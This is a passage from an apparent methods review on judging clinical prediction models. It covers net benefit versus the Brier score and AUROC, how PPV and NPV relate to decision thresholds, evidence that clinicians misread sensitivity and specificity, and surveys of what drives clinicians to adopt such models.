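Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe four common situations in which the Brier score ranks tests inappropriately. *A Consequentialist Critique* repeats their calculations. A highly sensitive test had a higher net benefit than a well-calibrated model (0.17 against 0.16 at a 5% threshold, and 0.09 against 0.05 at 20%) but a far worse Brier score (0.41 against 0.17). This was partly because a yes/no test gives no probabilities, so "yes" has to count as 100%. Restricting the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20% made it rank the tests almost as net benefit at 5% did.

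### What PPV and NPV show about net benefit

Once the doctor has a threshold, PPV and NPV can show whether a model is worth using at all. In *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, Hoessly (2026) uses this link to explain decision curves and make net benefit easier for clinicians to read. Other researchers had already noted the algebra for PPV.

A model beats acting on no one when its net benefit is above zero:

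TP − FP × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) and collecting the terms in t gives TP > t × (TP + FP), and therefore

TP / (TP + FP) > t.

The left-hand side is the PPV. So a model is better than acting on no one exactly when its PPV exceeds the threshold.

Acting on everyone differs from using the model only in what happens to the unflagged patients. It would catch the model's false negatives (FN) but also treat its true negatives (TN) needlessly. The model is better when the needless treatments would outweigh the extra events:

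TN × t/(1 − t) > FN, which rearranges to FN / (FN + TN) < t.

The left-hand side is now the event rate among unflagged patients, or 1 − NPV, so a model is better than acting on everyone exactly when that rate is below the threshold. Both conditions are common sense. If surgeons act at a risk of 10%, the patients they act on should have a risk above 10% and the patients they leave alone should have a risk below it.

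At the 10% threshold, 72% of the women ADNEX flagged had cancer, and 6% of the women it did not flag. It passes both tests, the second by a much smaller margin, and this is why it gains so much over operating on no one and so little over operating on everyone. The size of the gain follows from the same figures:

net benefit = flag rate × (PPV − t) / (1 − t).

For ADNEX this is 0.647 × 0.616 / 0.9, or 0.443, the same value as the usual formula gives.

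For a score with a fixed cut-off, the two conditions give the range of thresholds at which it is useful. In the invented example, A is useful between 1.8% and 20%, and B between 3.8% and 34%. The two are equally useful at about 8%, so a doctor should act on everyone if their threshold is below 1.8%, use A if it is between 1.8% and 8%, use B if it is between 8% and 34%, and act on no one if it is above 34%.

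TRANSFUSE, the blood transfusion score, can be read the same way. In Boston, 16.5% of flagged patients and 1.1% of unflagged patients needed blood, so the score helps a surgeon whose threshold for ordering blood is between those two risks. For aortic aneurysm repair, the range was about 30% to 60%. A surgeon with a 10% threshold should therefore use the score for surgical patients in general but order blood for every aneurysm repair.

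Hoessly also suggests plotting the PPV against the threshold, next to the decision curve. Decision curves flatten towards zero at high thresholds and become hard to read, but the PPV plot still shows whether the PPV is above the diagonal line, where it equals the threshold. A second line on the plot marks the PPV needed to beat acting on everyone.

### Wrong probabilities that do no harm, and right ones that do

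Both conditions require only that the flagged and unflagged groups fall on the correct sides of the threshold, so the probabilities need not be accurate. Flores and colleagues make the same point. A model that gives half its patients a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, when the true risks are 90% and 10%, is miscalibrated but leads to the right decision at any threshold between 20% and 80%.

A model with good calibration overall can still do harm in parts of the population. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%:

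| Predicted risk | Men: number and true risk | Women: number and true risk | True risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 men, 40% | 40 women, 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 40 men, 10% | 10 women, 60% | 20% |

Overall, the model is perfectly calibrated and beats both default strategies. But it selects ten men for treatment whose true risk is below the threshold, and leaves out ten women whose risk is above it. For men, treating no one would be better than using the model, and for women, treating everyone would be. A hospital with enough patients could detect this by calculating the PPV and NPV separately for each group.

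In real data, a model can have a higher AUROC for one group of patients but be better calibrated for another. Flores and colleagues examined the APACHE IV score's predictions of death in intensive care, using a public part of an American database. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The African American group was small, so Flores and colleagues present the result only as an illustration.

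### PERICARE: ten algorithms and three bedside scores

In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026) report the PERICARE study, which shows how far measures can diverge on the same patients. They trained ten algorithms on 707 patients at one Istanbul hospital to predict death, a serious heart problem or stroke within 30 days of noncardiac surgery. They then tested the algorithms, without refitting, on 378 patients at another.

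They compared the algorithms with three scores that doctors already use: the Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI); the ASA class, which rates the patient's general health; and AUB-HAS2, a newer points score. To get probabilities from each score, they fitted a one-variable regression at the first hospital and applied it unchanged at the second.

| Measure | Best of the 13 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Naive Bayes | 0.738 |
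| Brier score | Histogram gradient boosting | 0.087 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | ASA class | 0.994 |
| O:E ratio (ideal 1) | AUB-HAS2 | 1.46 |
| Net benefit at 5% | Naive Bayes | 0.068 |
| Net benefit at 10% | Histogram gradient boosting | 0.027 |
| Net benefit at 15% | Gradient boosting and histogram gradient boosting | 0.011 |

Five of the 13 models rank first on at least one measure, but in some cases this clearly doesn't mean the model predicts well. The ASA class, for example, had an almost ideal calibration slope, yet 2.7 times as many events occurred as it predicted.

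Naive Bayes, an algorithm that treats each variable as separate evidence, ranked the patients best but had poor calibration. It gave no patient a predicted risk above 7.2%, although 10.1% had an event. It therefore flagged no one at thresholds of 10% and 15%, and its net benefit at those thresholds was zero.

At a 5% threshold, however, that algorithm was the only one of the 13 models worth using. Acting on all 378 patients would have had a net benefit of 0.053, and the other nine algorithms and all three scores had less. By the NPV condition, this means that for each of those 12, more than 5% of the patients it left unflagged went on to have an event. All 13 underestimated the risk, because patients at the second hospital were older and about three times as likely to be having emergency surgery.

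Naive Bayes failed at the 10% threshold because of its probabilities, not its ranking. If doctors who act at a 10% risk had flagged every patient to whom it gave a risk of 5% or more, they would at worst have caught all 38 events with about 234 false alarms, given its net benefit of 0.068 at the 5% threshold. At the 10% threshold, where nine false alarms offset one event caught, the net benefit would then be 0.03, still higher than that of any other model. Doctors could not have known to do this without local data showing that a displayed 5% is really about 10%. Naive Bayes might therefore be a reasonable choice for a hospital willing to recalibrate it, but not for one that has to use the models as they are.

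This agrees with a mathematical result in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026). A higher AUROC raises the upper limit on a model's average net benefit across thresholds but does not change the lower limit. A model that ranks patients well can therefore still lead to poor decisions if its probabilities are wrong.

With only 38 events, the best-scoring models in the table could easily have been different. The interval for the AUROC of naive Bayes ran from 0.668 to 0.804, and its lead of 0.048 over AUB-HAS2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.235). The Brier scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.094, and giving every patient the average risk would have scored 0.090. At the 10% threshold, histogram gradient boosting led ordinary gradient boosting by 0.012. By the conversion in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), that lead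 is equivalent to between four and five events in the whole study. The training data also contained only 27 events. Erdoğan and colleagues treat the rankings as exploratory, and the results don't show that either boosting method is better than naive Bayes in general.

### Prostate and lung cancer: a higher AUROC and no use, a small gain and real use

Nam and colleagues (2011) compared two models that predict aggressive prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.72 and the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) model 0.67. Sunnybrook was also better calibrated. It overestimated risk, though only slightly for men at low risk, while the PCPT model underestimated risk for men at low risk and overestimated it for men at high risk. Sunnybrook's net benefit was higher too, so it was the better model on all three kinds of measure.

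Only the comparison with a default strategy of biopsying every man showed that neither model was much use, which nobody could have worked out from the two AUROCs. Biopsying every man was at least as good unless the threshold was well above 10%, and many doctors and patients would choose a biopsy at a lower risk than that. Judged by NPV, the men whom the models would have spared a biopsy at a 10% threshold were not at low enough risk to go without one.

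A lung cancer model improved decisions with an AUROC gain of only 0.02, whereas the Sunnybrook model was not useful despite a gain of 0.05. Raji and colleagues (2012) tested the lung cancer model as a way to choose people for CT screening. In one of their three cohorts, its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.74 for smoking duration alone, and about 30% more cancers occurred than it predicted. Its net benefit was still higher than that of using smoking duration alone or screening everyone, across the whole range of reasonable thresholds.

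The choice of model can greatly affect the advice a patient gets. *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator* tested two calculators on 5,841 Swedish men, 18% of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer. The median predicted risk was 20% with one calculator and 3.3% with the other. At a 10% cut-off, the two gave the same advice about a biopsy to 23% of the men.

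### How often the winner changes

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 kinds of model on 48 biomedical datasets with a yes/no outcome. For each dataset, it checked whether the model with the highest AUROC was also the best by other measures. A comparison across many datasets can show how often the measures disagree, which individual cases can't.

| Measure compared with AUROC | Datasets where the best model changed | Typical rank correlation with AUROC |
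|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 19 of 48 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 26 of 48 | 0.67 |
| Log loss | 28 of 48 | 0.61 |
| Expected calibration error | 44 of 48 | 0.13 |

The best model by Brier score differed from the best by AUROC more often when one outcome was more than twice as common as the other, as it is for most clinical events. The two differed in 16 of 23 such datasets, compared with 10 of the 25 more balanced ones.

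Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Choosing by it almost always gave a different model from choosing by the other measures, which is a reason not to rely on calibration alone. The model with the best average rank on this measure was among the worst at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A model that gave every patient the average risk would also be well calibrated, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish between patients.

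These figures probably overstate the practical problem. Across all 94 datasets in the benchmark, the ten leading models did not differ significantly from one another, so when the top model changes, the new one may often perform about as well as the old. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also chose each model's settings by AUROC, which may have made some models' probabilities worse than they could have been. Many of the datasets come from laboratory research, such as genomics, and the study didn't calculate net benefit. The study is good evidence that the choice between AUROC and a strictly proper measure often changes which model comes first, but weak evidence about how much patients would lose as a result.

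### When the familiar measures are enough

If one model has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another at the cut-offs doctors would use, it has the higher net benefit at every threshold, so choosing it doesn't require a decision curve. The PPV alone is enough to choose between two models that flag the same share of patients, because by Hoessly's formula the one with the higher PPV has the higher net benefit at every threshold. The PPV is also enough when the models have the same sensitivity, as eCART and NEWS roughly did at Yale, because a higher PPV then means fewer false alarms for the same number of events caught.

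When one model catches more events but also raises more false alarms, researchers can divide the extra false alarms by the extra events. In the ROCkeTS study, ADNEX flagged a net 22 more cancers than RMI and 121 more women without cancer, or 5.5 false alarms for each extra cancer. A surgeon who acts at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine false alarms per cancer, so ADNEX is the better choice at that threshold and at any other below about 15%. This calculation gives the same answer as net benefit and uses only counts that clinicians know.

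The familiar measures are misleading when researchers leave out the threshold or read one of a pair without the other. A PPV or NPV measured at one threshold can't show whether the model suits a doctor who would use another, because the model would flag different patients. Researchers need a decision curve for a model that doctors will use at different thresholds.

Accuracy, F1 and the Youden index are not safe for choosing between models, except at the thresholds where their built-in weights are right. They can rank the worse model higher, as accuracy did when recalibration improved ADNEX's probabilities. Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV report false positives and false negatives separately, so a reader who knows the threshold can still weigh one against the other.

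## Do clinicians read the familiar measures correctly?

The case for familiar measures rests on the assumption that a clinician who knows the word "sensitivity" can also use the figure. Using it means working out what it implies for a patient, such as how likely a woman is to have cancer once ADNEX has flagged her, which takes more than recognising the definition. To get that probability from the sensitivity and specificity, a doctor must combine them with the prevalence.

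Most of the evidence comes from research on diagnostic tests. It should also apply to prediction models, because a model with a fixed threshold gives a positive or negative result, as a test does.

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies that tested whether doctors, students or other health professionals understood information about a test's accuracy. Participants recognized definitions fairly well. Depending on the study, 76% to 88% identified the definition of sensitivity and 80% to 88% that of specificity. In one study, 61% identified the definition of PPV, compared with 76% for sensitivity. Participants found it much harder to explain a measure without a list of options. In another study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but only one could define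 any of them in an interview.

Participants interpreted the measures poorly. Thirteen studies reported how many participants could work out the probability of disease from the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and the share ranged from 0% to 61%. The range is wide partly because the studies set different problems. Most wrong answers after a positive result were too high. In one study, 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after a negative result than before it. Whiting and colleagues did not formally rate the studies' quality.

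*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) describes two common errors behind these answers, the inverse fallacy (mistaking the sensitivity for the PPV) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how rare the disease is). In an example from *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, a patient with a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, has a positive CT scan. The scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. Among 100 patients with the same initial risk, it would flag about four of the five fractures and 24 of the 95 intact wrists, so the chance of a fracture after a positive scan is only about 15%. A surgeon who mistook the sensitivity for the PPV would put it at 85%.

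### Estimates before and after a test

Doctors can also misjudge the probability of disease before they see any test result. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), 553 US practitioners, most of them doctors and just over half still in training, estimated the probability of disease in four ordinary primary care cases before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. The table shows the median estimates, followed in brackets by the range that the research evidence supports.

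| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

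All twelve estimates are too high, and these errors could affect treatment. After a positive exercise test, 78% of the practitioners would have treated the heart patient, although the evidence puts her risk at 11% or less.

Morgan and colleagues then separated practitioners' starting estimates from their adjustments after a test result. They divided each practitioner's odds after the test by the odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the practitioner had in effect applied. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9, which matches the evidence. For a positive exercise test it was 21, when it should have been between 2 and 3. A negative mammogram should have cut the odds of cancer to between a twentieth and a quarter of their previous value, but the median practitioner did not lower them at all. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation to the starting estimates.

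With a PPV measured in local patients, doctors don't have to estimate the probability of disease before the test or calculate the probability after it. But a doctor who thinks that 5% of women at a routine visit have breast cancer, when the true figure is about 0.25%, is unlikely to notice that a published PPV comes from a clinic where cancer is far more common.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in five Istanbul districts, found the same pattern. The doctors' median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before testing was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%.

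Some of the overestimation may come from how the doctors understood the question. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that they may have raised their stated probabilities to reflect the harm of missing a disease. This is plausible for pneumonia, where 72.5% of practitioners would have given antibiotics even after a clear X-ray. But it does not explain their answers to another question in the same survey, which involved no patient or treatment. Morgan and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the test would give one true positive and about 50 false positives, so the answer is about 2%. The median answer was 95%, and at least three-quarters of the practitioners answered 95%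 or more. Many had probably mistaken the specificity for the PPV.

### One test result in four formats

None of this shows whether doctors would do better if researchers presented the same figures differently. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 874 doctors, recruited through an online network and nearly all working in the UK.

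Every doctor read about Debbie, a 35-year-old woman who might have "Green syndrome", which the researchers invented so that nobody could rely on previous knowledge. Untreated, it could progress and carry a 5% risk of needing a wheelchair within 20 years. An effective drug existed, but it cost £30,000 and often had side effects. A brain biopsy would give a nearly certain diagnosis, at some risk to the patient. Debbie's doctor put her chance of having the disease at 50% and ordered a new blood test, which came back positive. The participants had to estimate her new probability of having the disease and say whether they would treat her, leave her untreated or order the biopsy.

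They received information about the blood test in one of four formats:

- **Text:** a short summary giving the sensitivity (60%), the specificity (90%) and the likelihood ratios.
- **Nomogram:** the text and a chart with three scales. The reader draws a straight line from the probability before the test through the likelihood ratio, and reads off the new probability where the line meets the third scale.
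- **Probability-modifying plot:** the text and a graph with the probability before the test on the horizontal axis and the probability after it on the vertical axis. One curve is for positive results and the other for negative ones.
- **Natural frequency tree:** the text and a diagram that divides 1,000 patients like Debbie into those with and without the disease, and then by test result.

The correct answer is 86%. By Bayes' rule, which is the PPV formula with Debbie's own probability in place of the prevalence, it is

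(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients like Debbie, 500 have the disease, and 300 of those test positive. Of the 500 without the disease, 50 test positive. So 300 of the 350 positive results are correct, or 86%.

| Format | Doctors | Correct probability | Would treat | Would order a biopsy | Would not treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
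| Text | 255 | 11.8% | 55.7% | 31.0% | 12.2% |
| Nomogram | 194 | 25.8% | 57.7% | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Natural frequency tree | 207 | 35.3% | 64.3% | 26.6% | 8.7% |
| Probability-modifying plot | 218 | 39.9% | 65.1% | 26.2% | 7.3% |

Most papers report a test in text alone, which was by far the worst format. Only seven of the 255 doctors given text alone left the question blank, and nearly all the rest answered incorrectly. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues counted answers within one percentage point of 86% as correct, and the results were similar when they allowed three points.

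The format also seems to have changed what doctors said they would do. The odds of choosing treatment were about 1.5 times as high with the plot as with text alone (interval 1.02 to 2.16). The odds ratio for the tree was similar (1.43), but its interval just included no effect. Doctors who chose treatment on average put Debbie's probability at 81%, compared with 71% for those who ordered a biopsy and 54% for those who would not treat. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for these probability estimates, the plot's effect on treatment disappeared, which suggests that the plot affected treatment by changing the estimates. The trial cannot show that the extra treatment was better for Debbie, because the scenario had no correct treatment decision.

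The doctors volunteered for an educational exercise, so other doctors may know less. The trial also used only one starting probability, 50%, and most of the models in the preceding sections predict much rarer events. For a patient with a 2% risk, a positive result on the same blood test would raise the probability to only about 11%. Doctors who neglect prevalence would make much larger errors in such cases, and the trial does not show whether the plot or the tree would still help them.

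The trial also included a quiz that directly tested doctors' understanding of the familiar measures. All four groups read about another test with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 50%, a PPV of 33% and an NPV of 95%, and answered five questions. The first four required only choosing the right figure or subtracting it from 100. For example, one asked for the probability of disease after a positive result, which is the PPV. The average score in each group was between 2.1 and 2.3 out of five, even though the doctors had all the measures on the screen.

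### Why counting patients helps

The tree in Ben-Shlomo's trial used natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people, divided by whether they have the condition and then by their test result. An example in the review by Whiting and colleagues gives the same information in both percentages and natural frequencies. In percentages, 1% of women have breast cancer, and mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram, as do 99 of the other 990. So 8 of the 107 women with a positive mammogram, or about 7.5%, have cancer.

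Counts are easier because they already include the prevalence. A reader who starts from percentages has to multiply each rate by the share of women it applies to, then add and divide. Counts leave only the addition and division. Readers can also see which group each count describes, whereas "80%" could be a share of women with cancer or of women with a positive result, a confusion that Whiting and colleagues think accounts for many of the errors.

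The counts have to come from one group. "Eighty of 100 women with cancer and ten of 100 women without it test positive" only restates the sensitivity and the false positive rate. A reader who added these counts would conclude that 80 of 90 women with positive results have cancer, which is wrong because it assumes that half the women tested have cancer.

All five of the studies in the review that compared natural frequencies with probabilities found more accurate answers with natural frequencies. In two of them, participants also took about 25% longer with probabilities. One randomised trial tested counts and pictures separately:

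| | Without a picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 23% correct | 68% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 48% correct | 73% correct |

In this trial, the picture helped more than the counts did, and adding counts to a picture helped little. The Ben-Shlomo results fit this fairly well, since the plot, which has no counts, did at least as well as the tree.

Even counts do not guarantee understanding. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems given as natural frequencies and 4% solved them given as probabilities. In the paper's own study, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the benefit.

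The doctors who saw the tree may have had a similar problem. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues asked how many patients with a positive result had the disease, 84% correctly answered 300, but only 35% gave the correct probability of disease after a positive result, 86%. At least 100 of the 207 doctors therefore found the count but not the probability. A validation paper should print both, for example that 300 of 350 flagged patients, or 86%, have the event.

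Professionals who evaluate tests may also benefit from seeing results as counts. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, asked 21 clinicians, policy makers and researchers to think aloud while reading one of three systematic reviews of diagnostic tests. Readers understood the results better when the review gave natural frequencies. But only one of the three reviews gave them, and it covered a different disease and had different readers from the others, which may partly explain the result.

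### Little evidence on AUROC, calibration plots and decision curves

Clinicians might understand the other measures no better than sensitivity, but few studies have checked. Whiting and colleagues found no study that tested whether health professionals understood the AUROC or ROC curves. In one survey in their review, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used ROC curves or likelihood ratios. For decision curves, the best-known evidence is still anecdotes from their advocates about speakers who could not explain the plot on their slide.

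Frey and colleagues (2025) tested the documentation of a sepsis model at a workshop with 24 people from several disciplines. On average, participants understood 65% of it. They had trouble with jargon, unexplained abbreviations and densely presented data, and asked for plainer language and visual aids. According to Mingels and colleagues, participants did not understand the Model Facts label, which was designed for clinicians and includes a table of performance and validation results. Because the study tested only one version, it cannot show whether the measures or the layout caused the difficulty.

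Two recent randomised studies concern the output that a doctor sees for a patient, rather than the figures that a hospital reads before choosing a model. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of presenting a hypothetical machine-learning algorithm affected how well cancer specialists judged patients' prognosis. A registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, examines whether it helps to update a model's prediction continuously or show its uncertainty. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared ways of presenting test accuracy to medical and psychology students, but the task was again to calculate a PPV. One reason for the gap, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, is that studies of clinicians and AI mostly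 examine whether clinicians would accept a tool, and seldom whether they can interpret its validation results.

### Is the measure at fault, or the format?

Sceptics can argue that these results remove the main reason for preferring familiar measures. Clinicians know the names, but many can't use the figures, and they tend to err towards thinking a patient has the disease. A hospital that reported sensitivity and specificity because "everyone understands them" would be wrong about most of its doctors.

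Defenders of the familiar measures can reply that the doctors failed at a calculation that a good paper would have done for them. In the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, every group received the same sensitivity and specificity, and the share of correct answers more than tripled when doctors also had the plot. On this view, researchers should keep the familiar measures and show them as counts.

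The evidence supports the defenders on format, since randomised trials have shown that it makes a large difference, but it supports them much less on familiarity. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues note that published studies seldom use the probability-modifying plot, so few of the doctors can have known it well. Yet with one sentence of instructions they did better with it than with the text they were used to, although most still got the answer wrong.

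Researchers can also express calibration and net benefit as counts, such as the 13 unnecessary operations that ADNEX avoids per 100 women. The AUROC is harder to express usefully this way because it counts pairs of patients, and a surgeon never has to choose which of two women has cancer.

Well-calibrated probabilities also spare the doctor the calculation that most participants got wrong, because a woman's predicted risk already takes account of how common cancer is among women like her. The doctor needs to know only whether the risk is above the threshold and whether the model is well calibrated locally. A calibration plot shows the latter, but nobody has tested whether clinicians can read one.

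### A trial that could decide

The experiments so far asked doctors to interpret one result for one patient. To find out which measures help people choose a model, researchers would have to give them models to choose between. A suitable trial could work like this:

1. Simulate patients whose true risks are known, and build pairs of models for them. In some pairs all the measures should favour the same model, and in others, such as ADNEX before and after recalibration, they should disagree.
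2. Tell every participant the prevalence in their own hospital and how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more event. Together with the true risks, this fixes which model is better, or whether acting on everyone would be better than either.
3. Randomise participants to one of three sets of measures: sensitivity, specificity and predictive values; the AUROC and a calibration plot; or net benefit with a decision curve.
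4. Within each set, randomise them again to the usual presentation or to one that states the results as numbers of patients wherever possible, with a picture.
5. Count how many participants choose the better option, and ask how confident they are.

If the format causes the misreading, the familiar measures should do much better as counts than as percentages. If familiarity itself matters, they should also beat net benefit when both appear as counts. The net benefit group would have some advantage because step 2 defines the better model the same way net benefit does, but its members would still have to read the curve at the right threshold.

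The prevalence in the participants' hospital should sometimes differ from the prevalence in the validation study. Participants who copy the published PPV would then choose wrongly, and the trial would measure how often this happens. The trial should also include events as rare as 2%, which the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues left out.

With about 170 people in each of its six groups, or roughly 1,000 in all, the trial would have 80% power to detect a rise from 50% choosing correctly in one group to 65% in another. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues recruited nearly that many in four months. The participants should include both doctors and members of the hospital teams that buy software, since those teams read validation results more often than doctors and may not make the same mistakes.

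## Does the choice of measure affect adoption and judgements of quality?

Doctors who understand a performance measure may still ignore it when deciding whether to use a model. Researchers have studied this decision by asking doctors what matters to them, having them choose between hypothetical products, and looking at which models hospitals use.

Doctors' stated intentions are weak evidence about whether they will use AI. Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, surveyed 941 doctors linked to US teaching programmes in 2023. Of the 795 who could not use AI at work or did not know whether they could, 82% said they would use it if allowed. Of the 146 who worked where AI was allowed, only 77 (53%) were using it. The gap is wide enough to support this conclusion even though the two groups may differ in other ways and doctors have had much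 more contact with AI since 2023.

### What clinicians say they value

Binuya, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked Dutch breast cancer clinicians what makes them start using a prediction model. They interviewed 16 clinicians, stopping when new interviews raised no new themes. From the answers they built a survey in which 146 clinicians rated each factor from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important). The table shows the ratings of the 137 who used models.

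| Factor | Median rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Available online | 9 | 8–10 |
| Free to use | 9 | 8–10 |
| Good clinical utility | 9 | 8–10 |
| Reliable development data | 9 | 8–10 |
| Good specificity | 8 | 8–9 |
| Good sensitivity | 8 | 8–8 |
| Used by colleagues | 8 | 8–9 |
| External validation | 8 | 7–9 |
| Good discrimination | 8 | 7–8 |
| Good calibration | 8 | 7–8 |
| Agrees with the clinician's gut feeling | 7 | 5–8 |
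| Built into the patient record system | 6 | 3–8 |

Binuya and colleagues conclude that practical factors outweigh technical ones, but the ratings support this only weakly. Reliable development data scored as high as free access, and most factors scored 8 or 9 because the survey did not make clinicians trade one factor against another. Clinicians rated sensitivity and specificity slightly higher than discrimination and calibration, which would fit a preference for familiar measures, but the medians are the same and the researchers did not test the difference.

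Many of the 16 clinicians interviewed mentioned discrimination or calibration, but they had no strong preference among measures and named no threshold for adequate performance. One thought the C-index, the AUROC, and the difference between predicted and observed risk "are all sort of measuring the same aspect". But the first two measure ranking and the last measures calibration, and ADNEX did well on one and badly on the other. Another clinician would not look into the statistics behind a tool that many doctors use, but would refuse to use it for an age group in which nobody had validated it. This clinician cared whether the tool had been validated, but hardly cared how well it had performed.

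Several clinicians complained about calibration without using the word. One felt that PREDICT, the breast cancer model that 93% of the model users knew, looked too much on "the bright side of life". Another said that a radiotherapy model built on very old data completely overestimated the risk of recurrence. These clinicians may care more about correct probabilities than their ratings suggest, although they judged the probabilities by experience instead of by a calibration plot.

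The specialists whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed did prefer sensitivity and specificity at thresholds tied to treatment. But they were reading documents about a model's performance, while the breast cancer clinicians were explaining why they use models at all. A clinician can easily prefer one measure in a results table and still use PREDICT without first looking at such a table.

The survey provides little evidence about clinicians who avoid models, because only nine respondents never used one, and four of these were radiologists, a group that found models less relevant to its work. The high ratings for free online access may also partly reflect PREDICT itself, which is a free website.

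The American doctors in the Ratnaparkhi survey put more weight on results. When asked what would encourage them to use AI, 81% chose proof of its success in clinical practice and 73% chose better integration into their workflow. The most common reservation, shared by 79%, was that AI would make clinical errors. But the survey did not vary the measure or its value, and the published answers do not show what the doctors would accept as proof, which could be a high AUROC, a randomised trial or a colleague's good experience. The sample may also lean towards doctors interested in AI, since only 645 of the 4,405 training programmes confirmed that they had passed the survey on.

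*Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 primary care clinicians, mostly from one health system. For colon, breast and lung cancer, the most popular output was a recommended interval until the next screening, ahead of the patient's five-year probability of cancer. A tool that gives only an interval has a decision threshold built in, and the clinician cannot tell if the underlying probabilities are wrong. The survey did not vary how the tools' accuracy was described.

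### How much a better figure is worth to doctors

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, so they have to trade one feature for another. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature influenced them. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, used this method to study AI that reads screening mammograms. In each of 15 tasks, 91 American primary care doctors and nurse practitioners saw two hypothetical AI products and could recommend one or leave the reading to a radiologist alone.

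The products differed in six attributes, each with three levels. Sensitivity, for example, was 85%, 89% or 94%, presented to participants as the share of cancers missed. Participants also saw that the average US radiologist misses about 15% of cancers and has a false-positive rate of 11%.

Hendrix measures an attribute's importance by the gap between the coefficients of its best and worst levels, as a share of the gaps for all six. Applied to the coefficients for the whole group, the calculation gives these weights:

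| Attribute | Least preferred level | Most preferred level | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 94% | 28% |
| Specificity | 85% | 94% | 18% |
| Understandable reasoning | To nobody | To clinicians | 16% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data only | Randomised trial | 13% |
| Radiologist's role | None | Confirms every image | 12% |
| Patients well represented in the data | 50% | 100% | 12% |

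Sensitivity influenced the doctors' choices most, but it carried less than a third of the total weight. Having evidence from a randomised trial instead of observational data influenced choices about as much as raising sensitivity from 89% to 94%. A developer whose model is only slightly more accurate than its rivals might therefore persuade these doctors to choose it by running a trial. The weights depend on the range of levels offered, so sensitivity would have counted for less if it had ranged only from 89% to 91%.

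The average also combines groups with different preferences. Hendrix's analysis divided the participants into three. In the largest group (45%), sensitivity was at least twice as important as any other attribute. Another 24% cared most about having a radiologist confirm every image, and the remaining 31% gave all six attributes similar weight.

The experiment varied only the value of each measure. Every participant saw sensitivity and specificity as percentages, and none saw an AUROC, a predictive value or a net benefit. The experiment therefore shows how strongly higher sensitivity or specificity influences doctors' choices, but not whether they would choose differently if the same accuracy were presented in another form.

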